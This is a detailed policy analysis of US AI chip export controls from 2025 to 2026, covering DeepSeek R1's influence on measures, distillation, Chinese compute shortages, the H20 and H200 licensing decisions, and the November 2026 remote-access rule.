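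Distillation cannot replace most of the computation that goes into a model. A million answers of 5,000 tokens each would total 5 billion tokens, or 0.03% of the text used to train V3. At o1's price, the answers would cost $300,000, about as much as R1's extra training. Even if all 13 million of MiniMax's alleged exchanges were that long, they would amount to less than half a percent of V3's training text. A company still needs thousands of chips for pretraining, but distillation can save it much of the later work of writing examples, grading answers and running experiments to discover which training methods produce the desired behaviour.

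Distillation is unlikely to be the main explanation for R1's abilities, because R1-Zero had learned to reason from problems whose answers software could check. It is a more plausible explanation for later models that act as agents, because good examples of that kind of work are harder to produce automatically.

The Decoder suggests that K3's poor results in hacking are indirect evidence of distillation. Anthropic blocks advanced hacking requests, so K3 would have learned programming and general knowledge from Claude's answers, but few hacking skills. The results fit this explanation, but K3 would probably have the same weakness if Moonshot had not trained it much on hacking.

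Anthropic, which competes with Chinese companies, says they have come close to American ones only because of their talent, their use of loopholes in the controls and distillation. It does not say how much each factor contributed. Taboga calls the effectiveness of distillation unresolved. Distillation probably helps Chinese developers follow new American models quickly, especially on tasks that customers and benchmarks emphasise. But it does not explain how they can train models with trillions of parameters, for which they needed the chips described above.

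### Rationing and delays in 2026

Moonshot paused new subscriptions for Kimi K3 in July 2026, which fits Heim's prediction that a chip shortage would mainly limit how many users a developer could serve. K3 was also the slowest of six leading models that Taboga compared, at 33 tokens per second, less than half the speed of Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol. Part of the wait comes from K3's size and long answers, which would strain any company's chips.

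The shortage has restricted some services but has not prevented wide use of AI, and larger Chinese companies still serve large numbers of people. Tencent's WorkBuddy, an AI assistant for office work, has more than 10 million daily users and processes over 100 trillion tokens a day, according to the Chinese blogger 卫夕指北 (2026), in *小微日活3000万*. Official Chinese estimates are that over 700 million people in the country had used generative AI by June 2026.

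The American rule of 16 November 2026 affected training more directly. It restricts overseas data centres from supplying Chinese companies with more than 12 million points of computing power. An H100 scores about 15,800 points, so the limit equals roughly 760 H100s, well under half the size of the cluster that DeepSeek used for V3.

Two days later, Tencent's president, Martin Lau, told investors that limits on both rented chips and the company's own would inevitably affect training, and that the next version of its Hunyuan model might take longer, according to TMTPost's *腾讯：可能需要更长时间才能推出下一个版本模型* (2026). The blogger adds that Tencent had withdrawn from some prepaid contracts for computing power, but that its cloud revenue and its ability to run existing models were unaffected for now. Tencent had been buying heavily, and its third-quarter prepayments of 86 billion yuan (about $13 billion) turned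 its net cash into net debt.

Alibaba warned that the rule could affect its plans for data centres abroad, according to *Chinese tech firms fear AI hits from US curbs after Nvidia fallout* (Chan, 2026). It also expected its cloud business to grow more slowly over the coming year and return to its earlier pace in 2028, according to *Chinese AI model development slows as US chip curbs tighten* (EconoTimes, 2026). *Alibaba and Tencent put their faith in Chinese chips* (Ganglani, 2026) reports that both companies hope Chinese chips will make up the shortfall.

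Smaller developers face the same problem. AFP's *US Chip Curbs Threaten to Derail China’s AI Labs* (2026) lists Z.ai, DeepSeek and Moonshot among the companies that the restrictions could slow down. DeepSeek was already rationing free use of its service. *The great game of squeezing AI compute access has intensified* (Lim, 2026) cites reports from November that the company had begun cutting off long conversations, capping daily use and restricting how much text a user could enter.

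The warnings are credible because executives who mislead investors risk penalties, and because admitting to a delay makes a company look weaker. But Tencent's revenue had fallen short of expectations and its operating profit was down 6%, so it also had a reason to emphasise a problem outside its control. The rule was two days old when Lau spoke, so his statement is a forecast, and only the release dates and scores of the next models will show how much the rule slowed Tencent. DeepSeek had complained of scarce hardware in April, so its limits may have had nothing to do with the rule.

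Even an article in Chinese state media, *US signals tighter chip curbs as China advances domestic alternatives* (Tao, 2026), quoted the telecoms expert Xiang Ligang as saying that the gap between the best Chinese and American models "could persist for quite some time". He thought China could still match or outdo the United States at making AI cheap and widely available. The Institute for Progress (2026) had estimated that an American rule of January 2026 could allow exports to China of up to a million H200 chips, with about four times the computing power that China could manufacture that year, but shipments had stopped by late November.

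### What this says about the controls

Brookings had predicted that other Chinese companies would find ways to train strong models on limited chips. Moonshot, Alibaba and Zhipu did release strong models, but at least one of them, Alibaba, also had access to advanced chips abroad. Supporters of the controls had predicted that the American lead in hardware would grow, and Nvidia's lead over Huawei did grow. The American lead in models hardly grew, partly because Chinese companies could still use Nvidia's chips.

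Smuggled and rented chips make up about half of ChinaTalk's total for China. At the rate of progress that Amodei guessed, halving a developer's computing power sets it back six months. By this rough calculation, Chinese models that were four to seven months behind might have been ten to thirteen months behind without those chips. The true effect would probably have been smaller, because companies could have moved chips from other work to training.

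China has less computing power partly because of the controls and partly because its companies spend less on AI chips. The AI Futures Project estimates that the controls make computing power about 60% more expensive for Chinese companies, which spent about a quarter as much on AI chips as American companies did in 2025. Together, these figures imply that American companies bought 6.4 times as much computing power, with most of the difference due to spending rather than price. This breakdown may understate the effect of the controls, since a company that cannot buy the chips it wants will also spend less.

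Critics argue that the controls promoted Chinese self-reliance, a view The Cipher Brief shares. The strongest evidence for it is the growth of Chinese chipmaking. According to *Escape Velocity*, by the consulting firm Futurum, Huawei's output of AI processors grew 13.9-fold in nine quarters, while CXMT, China's largest memory maker, grew 20.6-fold in eleven. Both rates are equivalent to about tripling every year.

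Growth from a small base is easier, and demand for AI chips would have risen without the controls. Beijing also created part of Huawei's protected market by restricting imports of the H20 after Washington allowed sales again in July 2025. Meanwhile, controls on chipmaking tools and memory held Huawei back. The pressure probably did make Chinese companies more willing to buy Chinese chips, and their orders helped to pay for expansion. So far, that expansion has added far less computing power than China could otherwise have gained from imported chips.

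Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial*, published in December 2026, models two future scenarios. In the first, the United States makes deals with China and lets Chinese companies rent chips through American cloud providers. In the second, it strictly enforces the limits on rented and smuggled chips and withdraws the licences for H200s. The table shows what multiple of Chinese companies' computing power the United States would have in each scenario.

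| Scenario | 2027 | 2030, if Chinese chip output grows slowly | 2030, if it grows quickly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deals with China | 7 | 5 | 3 |
| Strict enforcement | 12 | 17 | 5 |

Strict enforcement would double the American lead in computing power in 2027 from about six times to twelve, so Chinese companies would have about half as much as they otherwise would. This agrees with ChinaTalk's finding that about half of their supply came through smuggling and rental.

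At the same rate of Chinese production, strict enforcement leaves the United States further ahead in 2030. But critics of the controls argue that enforcement would make Chinese production grow faster. If it turned slow growth into fast growth, the US lead in 2030 would be fivefold under either policy, and strict enforcement would have made the lead larger for only a few years. Again, whether those years are worth it depends on how soon AI becomes powerful. Rhodium Group thinks the most likely outcome is a muddled policy somewhere between the two.

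Epoch AI's figures make fast growth look unlikely before 2028. It expects Nvidia to have 73 times as much high-bandwidth memory as Huawei in 2026 and 11 times as much in 2028. But it also expects the computing power Nvidia gets from each gigabyte of memory to rise from nearly three times Huawei's to nine times over the same period. If Huawei relied on Chinese memory, it would still make only about 1% as much computing power as Nvidia in 2028. Even if it smuggled in ten times as much high-bandwidth memory as Chinese factories could supply that year, its output would reach only about 11% of Nvidia's.

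## Which US measures of early 2025 did R1 cause?

R1 caused the bans on using DeepSeek on American government devices, a congressional investigation and an inquiry into how the company had bought its chips. It probably also hastened the April 2025 licence requirement for Nvidia's H20, the most important restriction of the period, though government staff had recommended it before R1 came out. The Stargate data centre plan and President Trump's executive order on AI were unrelated to DeepSeek.

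A measure's timing alone is poor evidence that R1 caused it. On 15 January 2025 the Biden administration made it much harder for Chinese companies to have advanced chips manufactured in Taiwan, as CSIS describes. If it had done so two weeks later, many people would have thought the rule was a response to R1. It helps to check whether anyone had drafted or announced a measure before 20 January, whether its text or sponsors cite DeepSeek, and whether something else would have been enough to cause it.

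Politicians use the news to argue for policies they already want, so a mention of DeepSeek doesn't prove that R1 caused a measure either. Howard Lutnick, Trump's nominee for Commerce Secretary, told senators on 29 January that DeepSeek had shown that "export controls not backed by tariffs are like a whack-a-mole model", according to the Washington Examiner's *Takeaways from Lutnick confirmation hearing for commerce secretary*. Trump had campaigned on tariffs for months before R1 was released.

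| Measure | Date in 2025 | Role of R1 | How sure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stargate | 21 January | Unrelated | Almost certain |
| Executive order on AI | 23 January | Unrelated | Almost certain |
| Bans on government devices | From late January | Caused | Almost certain |
| House China committee's letter | 29 January | Caused | Fairly sure |
| Senator Hawley's bill | 29 January | Hastened | Moderately sure |
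| Inquiry into purchases through Singapore | Reported 30 January | Caused | Fairly sure |
| Proposal to control remote access to chips | House first passed it in 2024 | Merely justified | Fairly sure |
| Licence requirement for the H20 | 9 April | Hastened | Moderately sure |
| House China committee's report | 16 April | Caused | Almost certain |
| Withdrawal of the AI Diffusion rule | 13 May | Unrelated | Fairly sure |
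| AI Action Plan as a whole | 23 July | Unrelated | Almost certain |
| The plan's order to evaluate Chinese models | 23 July | Caused | Moderately sure |

### Stargate and the January executive order

Trump presented Stargate at the White House on 21 January, the day after R1's release, with the heads of OpenAI, SoftBank and Oracle. The companies said they would invest $500 billion in American data centres over four years. They could not have arranged an investment of that size in a day. The Information, a technology news site, had reported in March 2024 that OpenAI and Microsoft were planning a $100 billion supercomputer called Stargate, and builders were already working on the first site in Texas when Trump spoke.

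On 23 January, Trump signed Executive Order 14179, which told agencies to review what they had done under President Biden's 2023 order on AI and undo whatever stood in the way of American "global AI dominance". It also gave his advisers 180 days to write an action plan. The order does not mention DeepSeek. The Republican Party had promised to repeal Biden's order in its 2024 platform, and Trump revoked it on his first day in office, the day R1 came out. The reasoning also predates R1. Abiri (2025), in *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, finds that policymakers in many countries have treated safety rules as a handicap in a contest over AI since 2022.

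A trade memorandum that Trump signed on 20 January mattered more for chips. In it, he told the Commerce Department and other agencies to review American export controls in light of developments involving "strategic adversaries or geopolitical rivals". R1 cannot have prompted this review, but people alarmed by R1 could submit their proposals to it.

### Measures that named DeepSeek

The US Navy told its personnel on 24 January not to use DeepSeek, three days before Nvidia's shares fell. Texas banned it from state government devices on 31 January, and New York and Virginia did the same in February. Two members of the House proposed in early February to ban it from all federal devices. These measures name DeepSeek, and there was little reason to ban the app before many people began using it.

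Congress had already used this method in December 2022, when it ordered the Chinese-owned video app TikTok off federal devices, and any popular Chinese chatbot would probably have met the same response. The main worry was about data, since DeepSeek disclosed in its privacy policy that it stored users' information on servers in China. This applies to the app and the website, but someone who runs R1's downloaded weights on their own computer sends DeepSeek nothing. The bans were therefore a response more to the app's sudden popularity, which R1 had caused, than to R1's capabilities.

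Other countries reacted just as fast. On 30 January, Italy's data protection authority ordered DeepSeek to stop processing Italians' data, after the company replied that European law did not apply to it. Taiwan told government agencies the next day not to use DeepSeek. Australia banned it from government devices on 4 February. Several South Korean ministries blocked access that week, and the country's privacy regulator then had new downloads of the app suspended until late April. Italy and South Korea went further than the American bans by using privacy law to protect the general public. None of these countries was competing with China to build the best models, so concern about data and security was enough to lead to a ban without the idea of a race.

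At his hearing in Washington on 29 January, Lutnick also said of DeepSeek that "they stole things, they broke in", according to The Washington Times (2025). He blamed American companies as well. LatestLY's *US Commerce Secretary Nominee Howard Lutnick Accuses DeepSeek* quotes him as saying that DeepSeek had relied on Meta's open platform and Nvidia's chips.

The same day, the leaders of the House committee on competition with China, the Republican John Moolenaar and the Democrat Raja Krishnamoorthi, wrote to Trump's national security adviser. In the letter, published by the House Select Committee on China (2025), they asked him to consider:

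- export controls on the H20 and on chips designed for inference;
- a ban on federal purchases of AI systems based on Chinese models "such as DeepSeek", with exceptions for intelligence and research;
- limits on Chinese AI in critical infrastructure;
- strict licensing for countries like Singapore unless they acted against the resale of chips to China.

Moolenaar and Krishnamoorthi presented these as suggestions for the review of export controls. The committee had written to the Commerce Department about chip rules on 2 January, so it would probably have sent the White House some proposals anyway. But the letter opens with DeepSeek, and the ban on federal purchases would be hard to explain without DeepSeek.

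Senator Josh Hawley, a Republican, introduced a bill that day to cut ties with China in AI. Export Compliance Daily's *More Lawmakers Scrutinize Move to Allow H20 Chip Sales to China* (2025) describes it as a ban on exporting AI technology to China. It would also have banned joint research, American investment and imports of Chinese AI. Read literally, the import ban could have made it a crime to download R1. Hawley's announcement referred to DeepSeek's launch, but he had been proposing restrictions on Chinese technology for years and might well have introduced something similar later. The bill had not become law by July, so R1 at most led him to propose it sooner.

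A day later Bloomberg reported that US officials were investigating whether DeepSeek had obtained restricted Nvidia chips through firms in Singapore. The Commerce Department was among the agencies involved. Singapore looked suspicious because it accounted for 22% of Nvidia's revenue in the quarter to October 2024. For the full financial year, CSIS puts Singapore's share at 18% of revenue by billing address but only 2% by shipping address. Most of the chips billed to Singapore therefore went elsewhere, but not necessarily to China, since international companies often buy through Singapore.

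Nobody would have investigated DeepSeek's purchases so urgently without its new models, but concern about smuggling through Singapore predated them. Warren and Hawley's (2025) letter to Lutnick cites a 2023 think tank report on chip smuggling and a July 2024 newspaper investigation. Singapore later arrested three people accused of helping to smuggle AI chips to China. CSIS suggests that Singapore's government may have been worried about its low ranking under the AI Diffusion rule, which would explain a crackdown even without DeepSeek.

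In *DeepSeek Unmasked* (2025), published on 16 April, the House Select Committee on China accused DeepSeek of sending Americans' data to China, censoring answers, copying American models and using restricted chips. An unnamed American AI executive told the committee that the US lead was "closer to three months" than the 18 months some people claimed. The committee's recommendations were broader than its investigation. According to Mintz (2025), they included more money for BIS, rewards for people who report violations, and closer monitoring of Chinese progress towards highly advanced AI. The committee also suggested barring federal agencies and contractors from buying Chinese models, according to Gizmodo's *U.S. House Panel Says China's DeepSeek AI Is a Profound Threat*.

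R1 clearly prompted the committee's report on DeepSeek, though the committee had long wanted stronger export controls. Some of the report's claims were weaker than they sounded. The press release, *Moolenaar, Krishnamoorthi Unveil Explosive Report on Chinese AI Firm DeepSeek* (2025), mentions more than 60,000 Nvidia chips that DeepSeek may have acquired by getting around the controls. SemiAnalysis's estimates for DeepSeek and High-Flyer add up to almost the same number, but only 10,000 of those chips, the H100s, had never been legal to sell to China. The H20s, half of the total, had required a licence for just one week when the report came out.

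Advocates used R1 to argue for controlling remote access to chips, but the proposal predated it. In 2024 the House passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would have let the Commerce Department restrict the renting of chips to Chinese companies, but the Senate did not take it up. On 30 January 2025 the Foundation for American Innovation called for the bill again, this time as a lesson from DeepSeek. DeepSeek had said it trained V3 on its own H800s, so its success provided little evidence about rented chips.

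### The licence requirement for the H20

On 9 April the government told Nvidia that it needed a licence to sell the H20 to China. Nvidia expected a charge of up to $5.5 billion for chips and orders it could no longer use. This was the only measure of the period that both met a demand members of Congress had made citing DeepSeek and cost an American company billions of dollars.

The idea of restricting the H20 was older than R1. Biden administration staff had recommended it, according to Bloomberg's *Trump officials discuss tighter curbs on Nvidia's China sales*, but officials left office without doing it. Staff had good reason to consider it because the December 2024 memory controls did not cover the H20.

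The proposal to restrict the H20 gained supporters quickly after R1. Trump officials were discussing it by 30 January, before the Senate had confirmed a Commerce Secretary, though Bloomberg's sources thought a decision was a long way off. On 3 February Hawley and the Democratic senator Elizabeth Warren wrote to Lutnick that "DeepSeek is an export control failure" and asked him to restrict the chip. They dated R1's release to the previous week, when the markets fell, although DeepSeek had published it two weeks before their letter. On 26 February Warren made the same request to Jeffrey Kessler, the nominee to run BIS, in a letter that twice used the phrase "in light of DeepSeek" (Senate Banking Committee, 2025). In March Anthropic asked the White House for similar restrictions.

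In January, Moolenaar and Krishnamoorthi had given the more direct reason that DeepSeek's model "made extensive use of Nvidia's H20 chip". That was probably not true of training, for which DeepSeek reported using H800s, but the company may well have used H20s to answer users' questions.

The better argument was about inference. BIS had set its limits when running models contributed little to improving them. *The H20 Problem*, from the Institute for Progress, explains how that had changed. Developers now use models to write training data for other models, and reinforcement learning requires a model to produce huge numbers of answers. Reasoning models also use more computation on every answer they give users.

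The H20 suits this work. According to ChinaTalk's *Ban the H20*, it has 96 gigabytes of memory compared with the H100's 80 and can generate 20% more tokens per second. The delay between tokens is 25% shorter when it handles only a few requests at a time. Nvidia could therefore sell Chinese companies a chip that outperformed the banned H100 at a task that was becoming more important.

This argument did not depend on R1. OpenAI had released o1-preview in September 2024, and the Institute for Progress wrote that engineers had seen the importance of inference chips almost a year before April 2025. R1 made the argument urgent because a Chinese company now had a strong reasoning model that any other Chinese company with enough chips could run.

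ByteDance and Tencent sharply increased their orders for Nvidia's H20 chips after DeepSeek's releases, according to ChinaTalk. In the first three months of 2025, Chinese technology companies bought or ordered $16 billion worth of H20s. The Institute for Progress estimated that this was 1.3 million chips, more than Nvidia had reportedly shipped to China in all of 2024. *Trump administration backs off Nvidia's 'H20' chip crackdown after Mar-a-Lago dinner* (Feng and Allyn, 2025) reports that the companies were also stockpiling because they expected a ban, so R1 was not the only reason for the orders. The size of the orders in turn strengthened the case for a ban.

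The government did not mention DeepSeek when it acted. According to NVIDIA's stock exchange filing (2025), officials said the requirement addressed the risk that the chips would end up in a Chinese supercomputer. A 2022 rule already prohibited supplying chips for such machines. The Institute for Progress calculated that the buyers would have to spread their 1.3 million H20s over about 500 data centres to keep each below the legal definition of a supercomputer, and considered this unlikely. A Commerce Department spokesperson referred only to Trump's directive "to safeguard our national and economic security", as Export Compliance Daily's *Nvidia, AMD Face New Restrictions on Chip Exports to China* (2025) reports.

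Judging by the requirement's technical terms, the people who drafted it had probably accepted the inference argument, whether or not they took it from the debate about DeepSeek. The requirement covered the H20 and any other chip that matched its memory bandwidth, its speed of exchanging data with other chips, or a combination of the two. Officials worried only about supercomputers would more naturally have limited computing speed. A limit on memory bandwidth fits a concern about inference, and the Institute for Progress had proposed one for that purpose.

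Trade policy is a competing explanation for the H20 restriction. Rhodium Group's *Back to the Future* points out that the government sent its letter to Nvidia on the day it raised tariffs on Chinese goods to 125%, shortly after China had restricted exports of seven rare earths, metals needed for magnets and electronics. In July, when the administration was about to let Nvidia sell the H20 again, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent called the restriction "a negotiating chip". Lutnick said the government had put the chips "in the trade deals with the magnets".

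Both remarks appear in a protest letter published by the House Select Committee on China Democrats (2025), which contrasts them with Kessler's testimony of 12 June. Kessler was asked whether he had approved any export controls to gain leverage in trade talks, and he said that controls were based on an assessment of national security and foreign policy interests. All three officials had a motive for what they said. Kessler could hardly tell Congress that he was using security powers to bargain over tariffs, and in July Bessent and Lutnick had to explain why they were giving up something the government had called a security measure.

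The sequence of events suggests that trade policy determined when the restriction was imposed but was not the reason it was planned. Feng and Allyn's sources said that the restriction had been in preparation for months and was ready to take effect that week. The White House then put it on hold after Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, attended a dinner at Trump's Mar-a-Lago club on 4 April, and one source said Nvidia had promised to invest in American data centres. Their article came out on 9 April, the same day the government sent its letter. If the sources were right, the White House changed its mind twice within a week, and the escalation of the trade war is the most obvious reason for the second change.

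Some of the pressure came too late to influence the restrictions. Warren wrote to Lutnick again on 14 April, demanding restrictions that the government had already imposed privately, and the House committee's report appeared two days later.

Even without R1, the administration might have restricted the H20 in 2025. Biden's staff had recommended it, inference was becoming more important, and the administration wanted leverage in the trade war. It was also planning tougher chip controls in general. Fortune (2025) reported in February that officials were pressing Japan and the Netherlands to stop their engineers from maintaining chipmaking machines in China. But Biden's officials had considered the same proposal and had not adopted it, and Nvidia was lobbying hard. R1 gave the restriction prominent supporters in both parties and increased the H20 orders that made it look urgent. There is perhaps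 a two-in-three chance that R1 brought the restriction forward, though internal BIS documents could easily change that estimate.

### The Diffusion rule and the AI Action Plan

BIS announced on 13 May that it would withdraw the AI Diffusion rule, Biden's worldwide licensing system for advanced chips. It said the rule would have stifled American innovation, burdened companies and damaged relations with the countries it put in a less favoured group. Nvidia and other technology companies had opposed the rule before R1 came out. Companies would have had to start complying two days after the announcement, which explains its timing.

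Warren and Hawley had cited DeepSeek as a reason to strengthen the rule. Their February letter made two main requests. The administration granted the one on the H20 in April, but did the opposite of the other in May. R1 may have helped opponents of the rule a little, because some people took it as proof that chip controls were futile. But BIS didn't use that argument, and the companies' objections were enough by themselves.

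The AI Action Plan came out on 23 July, a day after the 180-day deadline in Trump's January order. There would have been a plan with or without R1, but R1 may have influenced individual parts of it. The plan directs CAISI to study frontier models from China and publish evaluations of them. CAISI must also assess how widely people use foreign AI systems and whether those systems have security flaws or spread foreign influence. Lawmakers had raised these concerns about DeepSeek since January.

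Others had suggested similar work in response to DeepSeek. On 30 January the Foundation for American Innovation proposed that the AI Safety Institute, as CAISI was then called, should check open models for security problems. In April the Institute for Progress called for a team at the AI Safety Institute to assess the abilities of models from rival countries, and argued that such a team could have warned the government about DeepSeek. The plan's instruction covers Chinese models in general, but CAISI chose DeepSeek's for the first evaluation it published in response. CAISI already tested American models and might eventually have tested Chinese ones without R1. But R1 gave it a Chinese model that many Americans were using, and made comparing Chinese and American models politically valuable.

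## Why did chip policy loosen in 2025 and tighten again in 2026?

Chip policy loosened in 2025 mainly because President Trump wanted a trade truce with China and Nvidia had lobbied him to let it sell there. It tightened in November 2026, when an investigation into a Singaporean company that bought Nvidia chips became a political scandal. R1 had little to do with either change. People had cited DeepSeek as a reason both to sell chips and to withhold them, and the January 2026 rule that opened the way for sales of a much faster chip does not mention DeepSeek.

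| Date | Decision | Effect on China's access | Likeliest reason for the timing |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2025 | H20 sales may resume | Looser | Trade talks, Nvidia's lobbying |
| September 2025 | Entity List restrictions extend to subsidiaries | Tighter | Concern about evasion |
| November 2025 | BIS suspends that extension for a year | Looser | Trade truce |
| December 2025 | Trump approves H200 sales | Looser | Trade truce, Nvidia's lobbying |
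| January 2026 | BIS sets the conditions for H200 licences | Looser | Trump's December decision |
| 9 November 2026 | BIS prolongs the suspension | Looser | Trade truce |
| 19 November 2026 | Rule on remote access takes effect | Tighter | Megaspeed scandal |
| 23 November 2026 | Megaspeed and six other firms join the Entity List | Tighter | Megaspeed scandal |

### From the H20 to the H200

On 14 July 2025 Nvidia announced that the government, three months after it had begun requiring licences to sell the H20 in China, had promised to grant them. Jensen Huang, then Nvidia's chief executive, had met Trump a few days earlier. Lutnick and Bessent tied the decision to the trade talks.

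In August Trump confirmed that, as an unusual condition of these licences, Nvidia and its competitor AMD would give the government 15% of their revenue from the licensed chip sales to China. The US Constitution forbids taxes on exports, so the deal's legality was doubtful. Later that month Nvidia told investors that the government had issued no regulation to put the deal into effect. Critics also objected that if the chips were too dangerous to sell to China, giving the government a share of the revenue would not make them safe.

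By then the Chinese government was discouraging companies from buying Nvidia's chips. On 31 July China's internet regulator had summoned Nvidia over claims that the H20 had hidden features for tracking it or switching it off. Nvidia denied the claims. Officials urged companies to avoid the H20, and in September the regulator reportedly told large technology firms to stop ordering another Nvidia chip designed for China. Nvidia sold about $50 million worth of H20s in the quarter to October 2025, whereas Chinese companies had bought or ordered $16 billion worth in the first three months of the year.

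Trump went much further on 8 December 2025, when he announced that Nvidia could sell the H200 to approved customers in China and that the US government would take 25%. The H200 is an H100 with more and faster memory. It scores about 15,800 on BIS's measure of computing performance, 6.7 times the H20's score. Nvidia had never been allowed to sell China a chip this good, even when the H800 was legal.

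BIS turned the announcement into a rule that took effect on 15 January 2026. According to the text in the Federal Register (2026), it replaced the presumption of denial with case-by-case review for chips that score below 21,000 and have a memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second. An exporter has to meet several conditions:

- The chip must already have been on sale in the United States when the rule came out, and sales to China must not delay American orders or take factory capacity from chips for American users.
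- Total shipments of the product to China and Macau may not exceed half of what the seller has shipped to customers in the United States.
- An independent American laboratory must test a sample from each batch, on American soil, to confirm that the chips are no better than the application states.
- The buyer must screen its customers, and the application must list any remote users based in China and certain other countries, such as Russia and Iran.

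The conditions on supply address Allen's argument that any chip sold to China leaves one fewer for buyers elsewhere. They do little to limit how a Chinese company uses the chips it gets, apart from existing bans on military uses. BIS expected the change to add only about 100 licence applications a year, but a single application can cover a very large order.

The new policy applied only to users in China and Macau. If a Chinese company wanted to install H200s in its own data centre in Malaysia, its licence application still faced a presumption of denial from BIS. The same company could rent H200s from a Malaysian firm without a licence, and BIS did not close that gap for another ten months.

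### The argument for selling and the reply

In July 2025, Lutnick argued that the United States should sell China enough chips for its developers to get "addicted" to American technology. This adds to Nvidia's argument that a protected market strengthens Huawei. If Chinese developers depend on American chips, Washington can also threaten to cut off the supply.

Huang used DeepSeek to support this argument, treating R1 as evidence that withholding chips gained nothing. On a call with investors in May 2025, he named DeepSeek's models and Alibaba's Qwen among the best open models in the world. He argued that China would have AI whatever Washington did, and that the remaining question was whether that AI would run on American chips.

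Opponents replied that Chinese companies would use the chips to train and run models that compete with American ones. They, too, cited DeepSeek. In January 2026 Moolenaar, the chairman of the House committee on competition with China, wrote to Lutnick that records his committee had obtained from Nvidia showed that Nvidia engineers had helped DeepSeek train its models more efficiently. He saw DeepSeek as an example of what a Chinese company could do with Nvidia's products and advice, and he called for strict conditions on H200 sales.

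Both arguments depend on China buying the chips. When Beijing discouraged purchases of the H20, Huawei kept its protected market and Nvidia gained almost no influence, so the strategy Lutnick described had failed for that chip by the autumn of 2025. The danger opponents had warned about also shrank, because few of the chips arrived. Rented chips are better evidence that dependence gives Washington power, as Tencent's November 2026 warning about its next model showed. But using such power gives the other side a strong reason to find new suppliers, so a country may not be able to use it often.

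By December 2026 the two sides were arguing less about what Chinese companies had already done and more about how AI would develop. Rhodium Group identified recursive self-improvement, the use of AI to build better AI, as the central issue. Anthropic and many supporters of controls think that the first country to automate this process fully could gain a decisive lead, and that the United States has only a short time to use its advantage in computing power. They also argue that American companies can slow down for safety only if China does too. Huang and others who favour sales see self-improvement as another ordinary step in AI's development, with gradual effects.

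### The response to Kimi K3

Moonshot's Kimi K3 surprised Washington in July 2026 much as R1 had 18 months earlier, but no new chip rule followed quickly. Chow found officials and analysts facing three questions, none of them about how many chips China should be able to buy: how tightly to control access to the best American models, whether to restrict Chinese open-weight models in the United States, and how to get other countries to adopt American AI. Ryan Fedasiuk, who had just written that China had caught up, told Chow that he didn't think "anybody truly knows what's going on".

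Advice to the administration ranged from David Sacks's call for less regulation at home to Chris McGuire's call to cut off Chinese developers' computing power. Kratsios had accused Moonshot of distillation and of accessing restricted chips. If he was right about the chips, K3 strengthened the case for better enforcement, but the administration did not act on remote access until November.

Distillation is hard to stop with export controls, because a customer who sends questions to an American model receives only text. Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), an alert from a Washington law firm, says BIS has long held that a company is not exporting software when it lets foreigners use it on the company's American servers, as long as they cannot download the code. By that reasoning, even millions of exchanges with Claude would not count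 as exports. American developers can check who their customers are and close suspicious accounts, as Anthropic and OpenAI have tried to do, but a company can open new ones through intermediaries.

The AI Diffusion rule's control on model weights would not have stopped distillation either, since a developer can distill a model without obtaining its weights. BIS abolished that control in November 2026 when it formally withdrew most of the Diffusion rule, which it had never enforced. A limit on computing power does affect distillation indirectly, because a company still needs chips to train a model on the millions of answers it has collected.

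Congress was also considering stricter measures. The House had passed a bill by Michael Lawler, a New York Republican, to extend export controls to remote access, according to ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (2026). Senators had proposed letting Congress review licences for sales of advanced chips to China, requiring the Commerce Department to track where chips end up, and compelling allies such as the Netherlands and Japan to match American restrictions on sales to Chinese chipmakers. Congressional review of licences would directly limit a president's freedom to trade chips for concessions, as Trump had done with the H20. None of these measures had become law when BIS acted.

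### The rule of 19 November 2026

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) released its rule, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), on 16 November, the day Trump left for a trip to Asia on which he expected to meet Xi Jinping. The rule took effect when it was published three days later. The text uses "super intelligence" for AI throughout because an executive order had told agencies to use that term.

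Until then, renting chips to Chinese companies was legal because BIS had concluded in 2009, and again in 2014, that providing computing power over a network is not an export. BIS has not fully abandoned that position, but it now controls the chips according to how their owner will use them. Sellers need a licence to supply advanced chips to a data centre if they know the centre will provide "significant" computing power to companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in China, Macau or another country under an American arms embargo. In export law, knowing this includes being aware that it is highly probable.

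"Significant" means more than 12 million points on BIS's measure, equal to about 760 H100s. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that the limit applies to a single data centre or to a group of "linked" ones, which share work and data as one. The rule also covers chips already abroad. An operator that bought its chips for other customers needs a licence before renting more than the limit to a Chinese company. The rule still applies if the chips are in a foreign-made server, even if they are a tiny part of the finished product.

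Data centres that already served such customers have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence or "face future export restrictions". BIS exempted commercial recommender systems, which choose the products or videos people see, because it does not consider them the same threat to national security.

The definition makes it harder to rent chips for training than for inference. A Chinese company could try to rent slightly less than the limit from each of several unconnected providers. That would work for inference, because each group of chips can serve different users, but not for a large training run. BIS will also decide licences for these data centres case by case, without presuming denial, so a future agreement with Beijing could allow large rentals without changing the rule.

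Exporters now also need a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, which BIS considers more likely than most countries to let chips reach unauthorised users. The Commerce Secretary can add other countries. Companies with an American headquarters or parent are exempt if the seller reports the shipments. An American cloud company can therefore equip a data centre in Malaysia without this licence, while a local competitor has to apply. The American company still needs permission to rent more than the limit to Alibaba or ByteDance. BIS also threatened countries that tolerate evasion with penalties such as restrictions on their exports to the United States.

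The part on **foreign chip factories** tightens the January 2025 chip manufacturing rule that CSIS described, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) rule *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025). Under that rule, when a factory such as TSMC's makes an advanced processor for a designer that BIS has not approved, it must presume that the chip is a restricted one for AI data centres. The factory, or the company that packages the chip, can then show in one of several ways that it is not. BIS has now removed some of these options where the designer or its parent company is based in a country for which AI chips need a licence. It wants to stop Chinese firms from having AI chips made abroad under another description, as Huawei did with TSMC.

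The rule may face legal challenges. Morrison Foerster calls some of BIS's claims about earlier rentals "contestable". BIS now suggests that some of these rentals already needed a licence, but companies that relied on its 2009 and 2014 opinions had good reason to think they did not.

### The Megaspeed investigation

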